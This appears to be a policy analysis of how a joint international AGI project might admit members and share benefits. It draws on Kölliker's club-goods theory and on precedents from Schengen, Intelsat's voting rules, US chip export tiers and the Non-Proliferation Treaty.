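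Kölliker's theory explains why outsiders apply to join an inner group, but not whether the members will let them in. In 2011 the Commission judged that Bulgaria and Romania had met the technical conditions for joining Schengen, but admission required unanimity, and several governments, most recently Austria's, withheld their consent. Schengen members lifted checks on the two countries at airports and seaports in March 2024 and at land borders in January 2025, more than 13 years after the Commission's assessment. This brought full membership of the area to 29 countries, four of them outside the EU.

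Denmark obtained opt-outs from the euro, defence, justice and home affairs, and EU citizenship after its voters rejected the Maastricht Treaty in 1992. The citizenship opt-out soon lost its practical importance. In a referendum on 1 June 2022, just over three months after Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, about two-thirds of Danish voters chose to give up the defence opt-out. EU defence cooperation had been open to Denmark for decades, so the most likely explanation is a new sense of danger rather than a new benefit. The euro and justice opt-outs remain, and voters refused to relax the justice opt-out in 2015.

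Denmark may also have lost less by staying out than the theory implies. Research by Rebecca Adler-Nissen, which Holzinger and Schimmelfennig review, found that Danish and British officials kept their influence and adopted EU legislation even in areas their opt-outs covered.

The EU's growth broadly fits Downs and colleagues' argument for starting small, since it began with six committed states in the 1950s and now has 27 members and much deeper cooperation. But nobody can observe what a larger founding group would have achieved. Waiting until 1973 to admit the United Kingdom also did not bring its preferences into line with those of the other members. The Robert Schuman Foundation's *The acceleration of differentiated integration and enhanced cooperation* describes the Maastricht negotiations as a dispute between the United Kingdom and the other 11 members. The others went ahead by letting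 the United Kingdom opt out, which abandoned the identical policy for all members that the argument for starting small depends on.

### Three things an AGI project might produce

Kölliker wrote about European policies, so applying his theory to a joint AGI project is an untested extrapolation. Its prediction about whether outsiders follow an inner group would differ for each thing the project might produce.

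Access to useful models is excludable because the project can refuse or end API access. It is less clearly a network good. New members would share the costs, and a larger market would support more tools built on the same models. But every request uses chips that another member could have used, so access becomes a rival good when chips are scarce. Outsiders would still have a fairly strong reason to join if they could not get similar models elsewhere. The Centre for Future Generations' proposal to publish early model weights would weaken this reason. Forethought's proposal to offer some access to non-members in good standing would reward states for accepting limits but also give them less reason to join.

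Reduced catastrophic risk is not excludable, because members who prevent a disaster that would have spread across borders also protect outsiders. An outsider with its own AI industry could do even better by continuing to train large models while its competitors held back, and could attract their engineers and investors, much as a low-tax state attracts companies. The theory therefore predicts that safety alone would draw in few of the states whose restraint matters most. However, a government that believed its own training run could kill its citizens would have reason to stop whatever others did.

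A project could respond by making benefits or trade conditional on safety, as Forethought and MAGIC do. Such pressure may work better on more dependent states, since Holzinger and Schimmelfennig report that the EU's neighbours are more likely to adopt its rules if they depend on the EU much more than it depends on them. Tarvonia, with one data centre and imported chips, would depend heavily on the project. China would depend on it less and less as its own chip industry grew.

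Military advantage is also excludable, but its value depends on who lacks it. An ally would gain protection and shared capabilities, so it has a strong reason to join. The same advantage harms a rival, and existing members would lose much of that advantage if they admitted the rival. Schengen also put outsiders at a disadvantage, but they could expect to escape it by joining. A rival that expects the core to refuse it can escape only by building its own system, stealing the core's weights or finding other allies. The more members value the project for military superiority, the more strongly it would attract allies and push rivals into a competing project.

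## Intelsat's open membership and what its voting rules would do in an AGI project

A telephone network becomes more useful with every country that connects to it. In Kölliker's theory, such a benefit is the strongest attraction for outsiders, provided that members can withhold it. Intelsat, the international organisation that built a global network of communications satellites from 1964, mostly did not withhold it. Almost any state could join, and states that stayed outside could still buy the service. Forethought models its proposed AGI project on Intelsat, but with less open membership.

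### A closed beginning

The United States had the technology and money to build the network alone. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) gives several reasons why it did not. The American government wanted to win over developing countries in the Cold War, and a network imposed by one country would have served that aim poorly. It also wanted to prevent a monopoly by AT&T, a telephone company with little commercial reason to serve poor countries. Finally, it needed other governments to allow ground stations on their territory.

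Congress passed the Communications Satellite Act in 1962. The Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT, 1978) describes itself as a privately owned company, formed on 1 February 1963, that the Act requires to set up a global system with foreign organisations.

American officials decided within a month of the Act to keep the United Nations and developing countries out of the negotiations, because they feared that the Soviet Union would cause delays at the UN and expected developing countries to demand one vote per state. The Western European governments negotiated as a bloc, so the United States insisted on bringing in Canada, Japan and Australia as a counterweight. The talks finished in August 1964, two years after the Act, and most of the world could then join under rules that a few rich countries had written.

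### The rules of 1964

The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966) lists 19 founding states and their quotas, which set each state's votes and its share of the costs and ownership. The United States had 61%, the United Kingdom 8.4%, France and West Germany 6.1% each, and Vatican City 0.05%. According to Forethought, the negotiators based the quotas on estimates of international telephone traffic. Forethought gives the American share as 60.1%, which is probably a mistake because it does not fit the minimum share that Forethought also reports.

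Any other member of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that coordinates the use of radio frequencies, could sign within six months if Intelsat's governing committee approved its quota. After that, it could still join on financial conditions that the committee set. The agreement therefore gave the committee a vote on the financial terms of entry but no separate vote on whether an applicant was suitable.

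Every existing quota shrank in proportion to make room for newcomers, but the newcomers' original quotas could not total more than 17%. If they had reached that limit, each founder would have kept 83% of its original share. The United Kingdom would have fallen from 8.4% to about 7%, and the United States from 61% to 50.6%. The American government could therefore admit dozens of countries without losing its majority.

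That majority was not enough for 14 kinds of important decision. These needed the votes of the largest member plus 12.5 more, so the United States could block them but could not pass them alone. Canada, Japan and Australia together had only 8.5 votes, so at the start some Europeans had to agree as well. After 60 days without a decision, the requirement fell to 8.5 extra votes for budgets, contracts, launches and the choice of satellite, but not for newcomers' quotas or financial conditions. In principle, either the United States or a united Western Europe could have held up an applicant by refusing to agree on the price of its entry.

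The early growth in membership suggests that they seldom did so. Another 26 governments signed within the first six months, and four more joined later in 1965, although some of the signatures still needed approval at home. The newcomers included India, Indonesia, Algeria and Syria, which were not American allies.

### Why the United States accepted a smaller share

The founders agreed from the beginning that the 1964 rules would be temporary. Forethought describes this promise as a concession that secured a quick deal on terms that favoured the United States. All sides expected the American lead in technology to shrink, so the Europeans could hope for better terms later. The United States cared most about the early choice of satellite, because only some designs suited a network that reached poor countries. It was willing to give up influence once that choice was made.

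The 1964 text also required the permanent rules to keep membership open to all ITU members, protect existing investments and give every party a chance to contribute to general policy. Negotiations on those rules began in 1969, and the new agreement took effect on 12 February 1973.

The *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1981) changed the rules so that any ITU member could join without an admission vote or a negotiation over price. Each member invested in proportion to its use of the network, with a small minimum for members that used it very little. A country that began to make more satellite calls automatically got a larger share and more votes.

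No member could cast more than 40% of the votes on the board of governors, however much it used the network. The board divided any excess equally among the other governors. A substantive decision needed either at least four governors with two-thirds of the votes, or all but three of the governors, whatever their share of the votes. With 40%, the United States could block a decision under the two-thirds rule, but the remaining governors could overrule it if no more than two others sided with it.

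Smaller members gained in other ways. Groups of at least five members from the same region could claim seats on the board, up to five in total, however little they had invested. A new assembly gave every state one vote, although its powers were mostly over general policy. By 1979, COMSAT, which had managed the system from the start, had handed management to Intelsat's own staff.

The American share of the vote therefore fell from 61% in 1964 to at most 40% from 1973. Over the same period, the membership grew from 19 listed founders to more than 60 states. ITSO, the intergovernmental body that remained after Intelsat became a private company in 2001, has 149 member states, but this overstates the appeal of the original organisation because ITSO membership requires no financial contribution.

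### Non-members, China and the Soviet Union

Non-members could use Intelsat's satellites at the same rate as members for the same type of service. The board set the other conditions of access, and non-members could submit complaints through it. Only members had votes and earned a return on capital, and they had a better chance of winning contracts. They could also use inventions and technical data from jointly financed work without paying royalties.

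Taiwan was an early member under the name Republic of China. It gave notice in September 1976 and left in December. When the People's Republic of China joined on 16 August 1977, it declared Taiwan's earlier signatures void. The two governments were never members at the same time, so Intelsat is no precedent for Forethought's hope of having both China and Taiwan as members.

The Soviet Union belonged to the ITU, so it could have joined Intelsat at any time, but it was still outside when the UN registered the treaty in March 1981. The Soviet bloc instead set up Intersputnik, which remained small, although its *Establishment Agreement* calls it "an open international organization". Russia belongs to ITSO today.

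China gave up little by joining Intelsat. A member that wanted a separate system for international calls had to consult the others, who could examine whether it would cause Intelsat significant economic harm but could only make recommendations. Satellites used solely for national security were exempt. China's membership is therefore weak evidence of whether it would stop independent frontier training, as Forethought's plan requires. The Soviet Union's refusal to join shows that a rival may decline even when membership would require few concessions.

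### Where the comparison with AGI fails

Intelsat could share its technology widely because its members kept the most dangerous part, the launch rockets, out of the arrangement. These rockets could also carry nuclear warheads, and the 1964 agreement exempted technical data on them from its sharing rules. The United States also protected Intelsat's position through a 1965 presidential directive that prohibited American launches of communications satellites outside Intelsat. Europe had no launcher of its own for such satellites until 1979.

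In an AGI project, the weights contain both the commercial product and the dangerous capability. Founders could share API access and keep the weights, much as the United States shared satellite technology and kept its rockets. Control over chips could then work as control over launchers did, because a state that cannot get chips cannot easily build a rival system. But such control may not last, since Europe had its own launcher by the end of 1979.

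The military exemption would be harder to copy. Armed forces built their own satellite systems without preventing Intelsat from running a commercial network. If members of an AGI project could train any system they labelled as military, the ban on independent frontier training would have little force. Withdrawal would also have different consequences. A state that left Intelsat settled its accounts and could go on buying the service, whereas one that left an AGI project would take its scientists' knowledge with it, and perhaps its part of the encrypted weights.

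The United States depended little on its allies' technology in 1964, whereas AGI development depends on foreign chipmakers and researchers. Forethought thinks this could make a joint project more attractive to both sides, but it might also slow the talks by giving the allies more reason to hold out for better terms.

Forethought doesn't think these differences rule out the model. To address the military problem, it proposes either limiting membership, perhaps to the Five Eyes countries, or giving a small group of founders full access to the technology and later members less. Either approach would give up much of Intelsat's openness, which let even the smallest investor use the shared inventions.

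The promise of later renegotiation may also be worth less in an AGI project than it was in 1964. Like the 1964 agreement, Forethought's draft treaty is temporary, with permanent arrangements due within five years of AGI or in 2045, whichever comes first. In 1964 the weaker parties could wait because they expected the leader's advantage to shrink. After AGI, the leader's advantage might be larger than ever. The draft sets no principles for the permanent arrangements, whereas the 1964 agreement guaranteed that Intelsat would stay open to all ITU members.

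### Who could refuse an applicant

Forethought's proposal keeps Intelsat's link between investment and votes, but not its 1973 limit of 40%. The United States would have 52% of the equity and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would be for countries in good standing, and later members could buy the remaining 23% in stages. Votes would be allocated by equity, except that companies and individuals would have no votes.

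Most decisions need more than half the votes, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions need two-thirds. Excluding a willing applicant is a major decision, so willing applicants are admitted by default.

How open this makes the project depends on whose shares carry votes. The calculations below, which are not in Forethought's papers, apply its two-thirds rule to its percentages and count only the shares that carry votes. The draft is unclear on whether the 10% for countries in good standing carries votes, so the table shows both possibilities.

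| Who votes | United States | All nine founders | Could the United States exclude an applicant alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holders of all shares, with countries owning the whole 23% | 52% | 67% | No |
| Founders and countries in good standing; the 23% is unsold or belongs to companies | 52/77 = 67.5% | 67/77 = 87% | Yes |
| Founders only | 52/67 = 77.6% | 100% | Yes |
| Founders and countries that own the whole 23% | 52/90 = 57.8% | 67/90 = 74.4% | No |

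If all shares are voted, the nine founders have 67%, just above two-thirds, and the other countries have 33%, just below the third they would need to block an exclusion. The founders could therefore keep a country out on their own, but only if they were almost unanimous. If the United Kingdom, say, held 2% and voted to admit the applicant, the other eight would have 65% and would need some later members' votes to keep the applicant out.

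The first applicant would face a much less favourable vote, because no later member would have bought shares yet and companies that had bought some could not vote. The United States would have 67.5% of the votes, or 77.6% if countries in good standing had none, and could reject the applicant by itself. It would still need help from most of the other founders only if the project measured the two-thirds against all equity, including shares without votes.

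American control over admission could end quickly. The United States' 52% of the equity is two-thirds of the vote only while voting countries own no more than 78% in total. If countries in good standing vote, American control ends once later member countries own more than 1% of the equity. If they do not vote, it ends once later members own more than 11%. Each country admitted would therefore make it harder to exclude the next one. If the United States wants to keep control, it has a reason to refuse the first applicants and leave the shares to companies. The timing of share sales is not on Forethought's list of major decisions, so the United States could presumably also decide that alone.

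### Six founders out of nine

In Forethought's summary of the plan, a major decision also needs the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. The voting clause in the draft treaty mentions only two-thirds of the votes.

Suppose that Tarvonia is the first to apply and the United States wants to keep it out. Under the clause in the draft treaty, the American vote is enough. Under the summary, the United States needs five other founders to agree. If the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand do, it still needs one of the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. If all four refuse, Tarvonia gets in.

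The omission would affect more than admissions, because amending the treaty is also a major decision. Under the draft's clause, the United States could rewrite the treaty alone until other countries had bought enough shares, and could even abolish the rule that favours applicants. Forethought says that major decisions should place meaningful limits on American power, so it probably left the requirement out by mistake. Anyone who turned the draft into a real treaty would have to restore the requirement or find another rule with the same effect.

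Intelsat's 1964 voting formula set the threshold for a decision above the largest member's votes, so that member could never reach it alone, however the other shares changed. The 1973 rule let all but three of the governors decide, regardless of how many votes they held. Later members counted towards that number once they had a seat on the board. In Forethought's plan, only the original nine countries count towards the required six, however many join afterwards.

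Requiring six founders might also make the US government less willing to accept the plan. If China agreed to invest and to obey the rules, any four of the other founders could let it in over American objections. An American negotiator who wanted to prevent that would have a strong reason to prefer the draft treaty's clause.

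## Building AGI in one group and sharing its outputs with another

Most outsiders would have few or no votes in a joint AGI project, so what the project shared with them would matter more. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) distinguishes between sharing the resources used to develop AI, sharing access to finished systems, and sharing money. Within these categories, some things are much easier to take back than others. For example, a supplier can remotely cut off access to cloud computing, but not to an ordinary chip in another country.

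### From money to research knowledge

The table lists what a project could share, starting with the items that transfer the least power.

| What the project shares | What the recipient can do with it | What the core can take back |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Buy whatever is for sale | Future payments only |
| Finished products, such as medicines or weather forecasts | Use them for their purpose | Future supplies, but not a published formula |
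| API access | Use a general system for many tasks, within the provider's limits | All of it, at once |
| Dedicated capacity in the project's data centres | Run and adapt models, and train them if the project allows it | All of it, at once |
| Chips on the recipient's territory | Train and run its own models | Replacements and upgrades, but not the chips |
| Model weights | Run, alter and copy the system unsupervised | Nothing |
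| Research knowledge | Build the next system, given enough chips | Nothing |

The order is approximate, because a large enough payment could finance a rival laboratory, while a few hundred chips could not. It also depends on the recipient. Dennis and colleagues point out that training methods have limited value without the computing power and staff to use them. The same research knowledge would therefore be worth a lot to China and almost nothing to a small state without data centres.

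Even API access can give users something they keep, because they can use it to build imitations of the model. Ho and colleagues note that developers may restrict access to prevent this. Chips may become easier to control, since future designs could include mechanisms that limit what a chip can do after delivery. Dennis and colleagues caution that these mechanisms need substantial research, and the recipient would have to accept outside monitoring of its own hardware.

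A cautious core would offer API access and hosted computing capacity because it could withdraw them if a recipient broke the rules, but it could also withdraw them without cause. A government that had rebuilt its hospitals and tax office around the project's models would then be worse off than if it had never received them. The threat of withdrawal alone might be enough to extract concessions on unrelated matters. Having the model weights would free the recipient from this dependence, but the weights are what the core has most reason to keep.

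Published designs and money already paid are the exceptions, because the recipient keeps them and they transfer little power. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) describes how Volvo let other manufacturers use its patented three-point seat belt, invented in 1959, without paying royalties. A project could publish the formula for a new drug in the same way. Paying large sums early would be harder, because the project would have to finance its training runs long before it made a profit.

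O'Keefe wants benefits that empower recipients but that a defector could not keep. He suggests subsidised access to models, help adapting them to local needs, dedicated capacity for running them, training for local experts, and cash. Recipients would keep the skills and the cash, but the core could stop everything else. His requirement protects the core, but it does not protect a recipient that closes its laboratory and then stops receiving the benefits.

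### What good standing would pay

Forethought's plan would offer non-members in good standing restricted API access, trade in AI products, a share of equity, and a promise not to use AI to violate their sovereignty. The plan's summary describes the API access as cheap, but the draft treaty promises only that these countries can buy access to models the project has chosen to make generally available, and does not mention a discount.

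Price matters in poor countries. According to Dennis and colleagues, moderate monthly use of a leading model through its API cost about $18 in early 2025, roughly 9% of monthly economic output per person in India and 17% in Ethiopia. Prices were falling quickly, but about a third of the world's population had no reliable internet connection.

Trade in AI products is a benefit only because the project would otherwise forbid it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* reviews a proposal that uses the same incentive, requiring certified states to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. Dennis and colleagues think this kind of offer could be a form of coercion, in which powerful states block a technology that would have spread through the market, then relax the controls in return for concessions.

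The promise on sovereignty requires no sacrifice from the core until the core wants to break it. The draft treaty also promises a "fair share of newly-valuable resources" but doesn't define "fair".

The share of equity is the only item with a formula. The plan splits the reserved 10% in half, with one half shared equally among these countries and the other in proportion to population. If *N* countries are in good standing, each receives 5%/*N* plus 5% multiplied by its share of their combined population.

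The calculation below is not in Forethought's note. It assumes that all 193 UN member states are in good standing, that the founders also receive part of the 10%, and that the project distributes $1 trillion in profits each year, a round number chosen only to show the scale. It uses populations of 8.2 billion for the world, 1.45 billion for India and 10,000 for Tuvalu.

| | Equal half | Population half | Total | Yearly payment | Payment per person |
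|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 0.026% | 0.884% | 0.910% | $9.1 billion | about $6 |
| Tuvalu | 0.026% | 0.000006% | 0.026% | $259 million | about $26,000 |

India has 145,000 times as many people as Tuvalu but would receive only 35 times as much money. Any country with fewer than about 42 million people would receive more under this formula than under one based on population alone.

Under the formula, a country's payment does not depend on what it gives up. If Tarvonia had five million people, it would receive about $290 million a year, only slightly more than Tuvalu, which has no AI industry to restrain. Forethought wants non-members to benefit partly so that they do not race or steal weights, but most of the money would go to countries that could do neither. A project that cared mainly about restraint would pay Tarvonia more, though other governments might then start training programmes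 to be paid to stop them.

Countries in good standing would also profit when others lost that status. If the founders took no part of the 10% and China and Russia were not in good standing, about 5.9 billion people in 182 countries would share the 10%, and India's part would rise from 0.91% to about 1.26%. If the reserved shares carried votes, their holders would have a financial interest in every decision about who was in good standing.

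### Why the core might break its word

Outsiders would have to stop their training programmes while the core was still building AGI, but they would receive most of the benefits only afterwards. During construction, the core needs their restraint, and perhaps their engineers and their help in enforcing export controls. Once it has AGI, it may need none of these, and it may also have a military advantage that makes retaliation hopeless. Outsiders would therefore have the least influence over the core when its promises were most valuable to them.

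*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) contrasts two reasons for sharing benefits. One is the moral premise, which Brundage also starts from, that people who share the risks should share the gains. The other treats sharing as part of a deal, as in the Nagoya Protocol, where shared benefits can crudely be seen as payment for genetic resources. A deal is stable only while each side has something the other wants, so if the core no longer needs anything from outsiders, only the moral reason for sharing remains.

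Gabriel and Kasirzadeh defend a strong version of the moral reason, arguing that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from transformative technology, including people who contributed nothing to it. On this view, the core would still owe outsiders a share after it stopped needing them. Outsiders could appeal to this claim but could not enforce it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh also do not offer a detailed plan for delivering the benefits, and they accept that their argument from human rights loses force once people's basic needs are met.

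The record of foreign aid is discouraging for supporters of sharing, who might reply that AGI would make the core so rich that it would hardly notice the cost of keeping its promises. The UN has long asked rich countries to give 0.7% of their national income in aid, but according to Dennis and colleagues, only five of 31 donor countries exceeded that target in 2023.

Companies have also found such promises hard to keep as the sums grew. OpenAI initially capped its investors' returns and assigned any profit above the cap to a non-profit. Dennis and colleagues write that by early 2025 it was reportedly planning to drop this arrangement to attract more investment.

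The core would have more reason to keep promises that serve its own interests, so outsiders could rely on those promises without trusting its generosity. For example, the core would be safer if other countries had good cyber defences and could detect new pathogens early, because attacks and epidemics cross borders. Dennis and colleagues give a precedent from space, where the United States shares tracking data even with China to prevent satellites from colliding.

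Competition could also give the core a continuing reason to treat its partners well, if it could lose them to China. JOLT Digest's *Seizing Global AI Regulation*, a commentary on O'Keefe's proposal, discusses one possible benefit to the United States of sharing its most advanced technology, which is that sharing first would stop China from making a similar offer and building its own alliance.

Forethought, however, wants its project to have at least a temporary monopoly on AGI, which would leave outsiders with no other supplier. Outsiders therefore have the most reason to fear a broken promise if the project achieves everything its designers want. They have less reason if a rival survives, or if progress is slow enough that the core still needs foreign factories and materials for many years.

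### Equity, data centres, kill switches and split weights

Equity gives a country a legal claim to profits, and its value rises with the project's. Under Forethought's draft, however, a country in good standing keeps its shares only as long as it keeps that status, and at first the United States might have enough votes to revoke that status on its own.

The project could also leave shareholders with little profit to divide. It could transfer the commercial rights in its models to a private company by a two-thirds vote, and most of the earnings might then go to that company's owners. A country worried about this could buy shares in AI and chip companies on the open market, and a vote on its good standing would not affect those shares. But it would need the money to buy them, and a host government could still seize the gains.

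The other three devices are the founders' safeguards against an American takeover. With half of the project's computing capacity in other countries, an American government that broke the agreement could lose access to that half but would still have the rest. If the system could already do the work of human experts, losing half its chips would seriously delay the government but would be unlikely to defeat it.

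Kill switches would let each founder's leadership shut down data centres, including those in the United States. A founder that used its switch would also lose its own access, so the threat is most believable in an extreme case, such as an attempted takeover, and much less believable in a quarrel over unpaid profits. Any founder could also use the threat to blackmail the others. A government that controlled a data centre might disconnect the switch before anyone could use it.

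Splitting the weights would let any four of the nine founders veto a model's use, because six must agree to decrypt it. This protects weights in storage better than weights in use. A model normally has to be decrypted in a chip's memory before it can run, so whoever controls the data centre may be able to copy it. Specialised hardware can make copying harder, but it would have to withstand attacks by a state that owned the site.

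Splitting the weights also doesn't divide the research knowledge. Forethought proposes hiring one or more companies to develop AGI, and its three examples, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, all have American owners. Their engineers would know how they had built the system and, with half of the computing capacity on American soil, might be able to rebuild it without asking the other founders.

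The draft treaty provides for dividing the data centres, but its clauses don't mention kill switches or split weights. A government that joined because of the plan's summary would need to insist that the treaty include them.

None of these three devices would give an outsider a switch, a data centre or a part of the weights. Outsiders would benefit only if some founders were willing to use theirs on outsiders' behalf. The Netherlands might shut down a data centre to prevent an American takeover, but it would be much less likely to shut one down over Tarvonia's loss of API access.

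A project could give outsiders some control by, for example, adding a second lock to the weights and giving the key to representatives of the countries in good standing. They would learn nothing about the model but could refuse to unlock the next one if the core had stopped sharing the benefits. The founders have an obvious reason to reject this idea, because they would need outsiders' consent in an emergency, when a delay might be dangerous.

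A less demanding precaution is to exchange concessions in small steps. Tarvonia could suspend its training programme for a year at a time, keep its staff and chips, and resume if the payments stopped. This would protect it well at first, but after several years its company would be so far behind that resuming might no longer be realistic.

### The AI Diffusion rule

The US government has tried to set up tiers of access on its own. In January 2025, as the Biden administration was ending, the US export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), published the AI Diffusion rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* explains that the rule expanded controls on advanced chips and model weights and set security requirements for storing the chips.

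The rule divided the world into three groups. Chip exports to the first faced few restrictions, those to the second moderate restrictions and those to the third significant restrictions, according to Mondaq's *Reversal of Certain Artificial Intelligence Export Control Rules*. The rule's list of favoured destinations, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025), names the United States and 18 others. It includes all nine of Forethought's proposed founders, as well as Taiwan.

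The list split the European Union, with ten of its 27 members in the first group, including France, Germany and Spain. Poland and Luxembourg were not in that group, although companies in the EU's single market expect to trade on equal terms. Both countries later helped found the European Future AI Initiative.

A country outside the first group could qualify for a higher national allocation of chips if its government gave certain assurances to the United States. The list of countries that had done so was still blank in late July 2025, according to CustomsMobile. This is weak evidence of whether the route would have worked, since the US government had abandoned the rule after only four months.

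BIS announced the rescission on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) gave two main reasons: the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". The first reason echoed complaints from industry. Kharon reports that some AI companies had spoken out against the rule, most notably Nvidia, whose chip exports it would have limited.

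The second reason is more relevant to a joint project. The Trump administration had a political interest in criticising its predecessor, so its statement is not good evidence of how offended the countries were. But it shows that a US government was willing to treat the label itself as diplomatically harmful. Many of these countries could buy American chips more freely before the rule, so the second tier was a demotion for them. A new project could avoid some of this resentment if its lower tiers gave states something they had not had before.

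The rescission also shows that a status is worth little when one government can change it alone. The countries in the first group had a privilege in January and lost it in May, when the tiers were abolished. A treaty would be harder to undo than an export regulation, which is an argument for putting any promise to outsiders in a treaty.

American policy then moved towards selling more technology abroad while keeping it from China. In October 2025 the Department of Commerce launched the American AI Exports Program to promote packages of American AI technology to other countries. According to Baker Botts' *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program*, the program aims to strengthen American leadership and reduce other countries' dependence on AI from foreign adversaries. A country that bought such a package might become dependent on the United States instead.

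### Access that companies control

AI companies also decide which countries may use their models. In January 2025, according to Dennis and colleagues, OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude were all unavailable in Belarus, China, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Syria. Access in other countries varied by company and product. Venezuelans could use Gemini but not ChatGPT or Claude, and people in Myanmar could use Gemini's website but not its API.

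People in these countries still had an alternative, because some developers had published the weights of models nearly as capable. Users in more than 150 countries had downloaded models such as Meta's Llama 2 hundreds of millions of times. If a joint project had a monopoly on AGI and kept the weights, a country that lost its API access would have no comparable model to download.

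## The Non-Proliferation Treaty's two classes of member

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) has divided its members into two classes since 1970, whereas the American tiers for chip exports lasted four months. Nearly every state has accepted the NPT's lower class. The treaty is the closest precedent for a joint AGI project that reserves the most dangerous work for its founders and inspects everyone else.

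### A class closed by date

Article IX of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, France and China had done so. Any other state can join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, and nothing it does afterwards can change that status.

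The cut-off date did have advantages. It had already passed when the treaty opened for signature in July 1968, so no government could rush to test a bomb to qualify. It also leaves nothing to the members' judgement, unlike a condition such as "shared values".

Moving the date would require an amendment approved by a majority of the parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every party with a seat on the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites. Any one of the five can therefore block the admission of new nuclear-weapon states.

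### What each class promised

| Article | Nuclear-weapon states | Non-nuclear-weapon states |
|---|---|---|
| I and II | Must not give nuclear weapons to anyone, or help states without them to make them | Must not make or acquire nuclear weapons |
| III | No duty to accept inspections | Must accept IAEA safeguards on all fissionable material in peaceful use |
| IV | Must help others develop civil nuclear energy if they are able to | Have a right to civil nuclear energy and to the "fullest possible exchange" of technology for it |
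| VI | Must negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament | Have the same duty, but no weapons to give up |

Safeguards are inspections and accounts of nuclear material, meant to show that a state has not diverted any of it to weapons. A non-nuclear-weapon state that joins the treaty must begin negotiating its safeguards agreement by the day it joins, and the agreement must take effect within 18 months. The five states in the upper class have a duty to disarm, but it has no inspectors and no deadline, only a call for the arms race to end "at an early date". The five have voluntarily let the IAEA into some of their civil sites.

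Article V promised non-nuclear-weapon states the use of nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes, such as excavation, at a price that excluded research and development costs, but none ever received this benefit. The offer resembles API access at running cost. The Soviet Union did use some peaceful explosions at home, for example to seal runaway gas wells. The treaty also contains no promise to defend non-nuclear-weapon states or to refrain from attacking their nuclear sites, although its preamble recalls the UN Charter's general ban on force.

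### Outsiders with and without a place waiting

China and France qualified to join as nuclear-weapon states but stayed out for more than two decades. China had condemned the treaty as discriminatory, while France said in 1968 that it would behave as if it had signed. Both joined in 1992 without giving up any warheads, but they accepted limits on their nuclear exports and on nuclear help to other states. These limits mattered for China because American officials had long suspected it of helping Pakistan to build a bomb.

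South Africa had to give up its nuclear weapons to join. It had secretly built six, but because it had none in 1967, it could enter only as a non-nuclear-weapon state. It dismantled them and joined in July 1991. President F. W. de Klerk disclosed the programme in 1993, and the IAEA examined its records and sites to check that no material was missing.

South Africa's decision probably owed more to the end of the Cold War, the withdrawal of Cuban troops from Angola and the approaching end of apartheid than to anything the treaty offered. The treaty still gave the government a recognised way to prove that it had disarmed. Like Denmark when it changed its mind on EU defence, South Africa joined an existing arrangement after its own circumstances had changed.

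Ukraine also joined the lower class, in December 1994, after agreeing to send the Soviet warheads on its territory to Russia. In return, Russia, the United States and the United Kingdom promised to respect Ukraine's borders. Russia seized Crimea twenty years later. Ukraine had never had full control of the warheads, so it is unclear how much security it gave up, but it could not get them back after Russia broke its promise.

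India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty. India first exploded a nuclear device in 1974, and Pakistan tested its first weapons in 1998. Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons. All three would have to disarm to become members, as South Africa did, because the treaty has no intermediate status for a state that keeps its weapons but accepts limits on them.

North Korea joined the treaty in 1985, announced its withdrawal in January 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. Article X allows a state to leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. North Korea claimed that it needed to give only one day's notice, because it had served almost all of an earlier notice period in 1993 before suspending its withdrawal. The other parties have never agreed on whether it legally left.

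### The exemption for India

India's 1974 test used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. In response, exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which sets common rules for nuclear trade. From 1992 its members generally refused to supply any state that the treaty did not recognize as a nuclear-weapon state unless all of that state's nuclear activities were under safeguards. India could not meet this condition without giving up its weapons.

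In September 2008 the group's 45 governments exempted India from the condition, under strong American pressure and despite the reluctance of Austria, Ireland and New Zealand. India had agreed to separate its civil reactors from its military ones and to put 14 of its 22 power reactors, including those under construction, under safeguards. It also promised to:

- accept wider inspection powers for the IAEA at its civil sites
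- keep to its voluntary halt on nuclear tests
- bring its export controls into line with the group's rules
- withhold enrichment and reprocessing technology from states that did not already have it
- support negotiations on a treaty to end the production of material for weapons

Supporters argued that a partly inspected India was better than an isolated one, and that India had a good record of not passing on nuclear technology. But India was already doing several of the things it promised. It had not tested since 1998, and earlier supply contracts already required inspections at six of the 14 reactors. The exemption therefore brought eight more reactors under inspection, and added the wider inspection powers and a firmer commitment on exports.

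Opponents objected that India got the nuclear trade for which other states had given up the right to a bomb. India accepted no limit on its arsenal, which has more than doubled since, and could save its own uranium for weapons by importing fuel. Pakistan asked for a similar deal, did not get one, and has since cited India's exemption as a reason for blocking talks on the treaty that India had promised to support.

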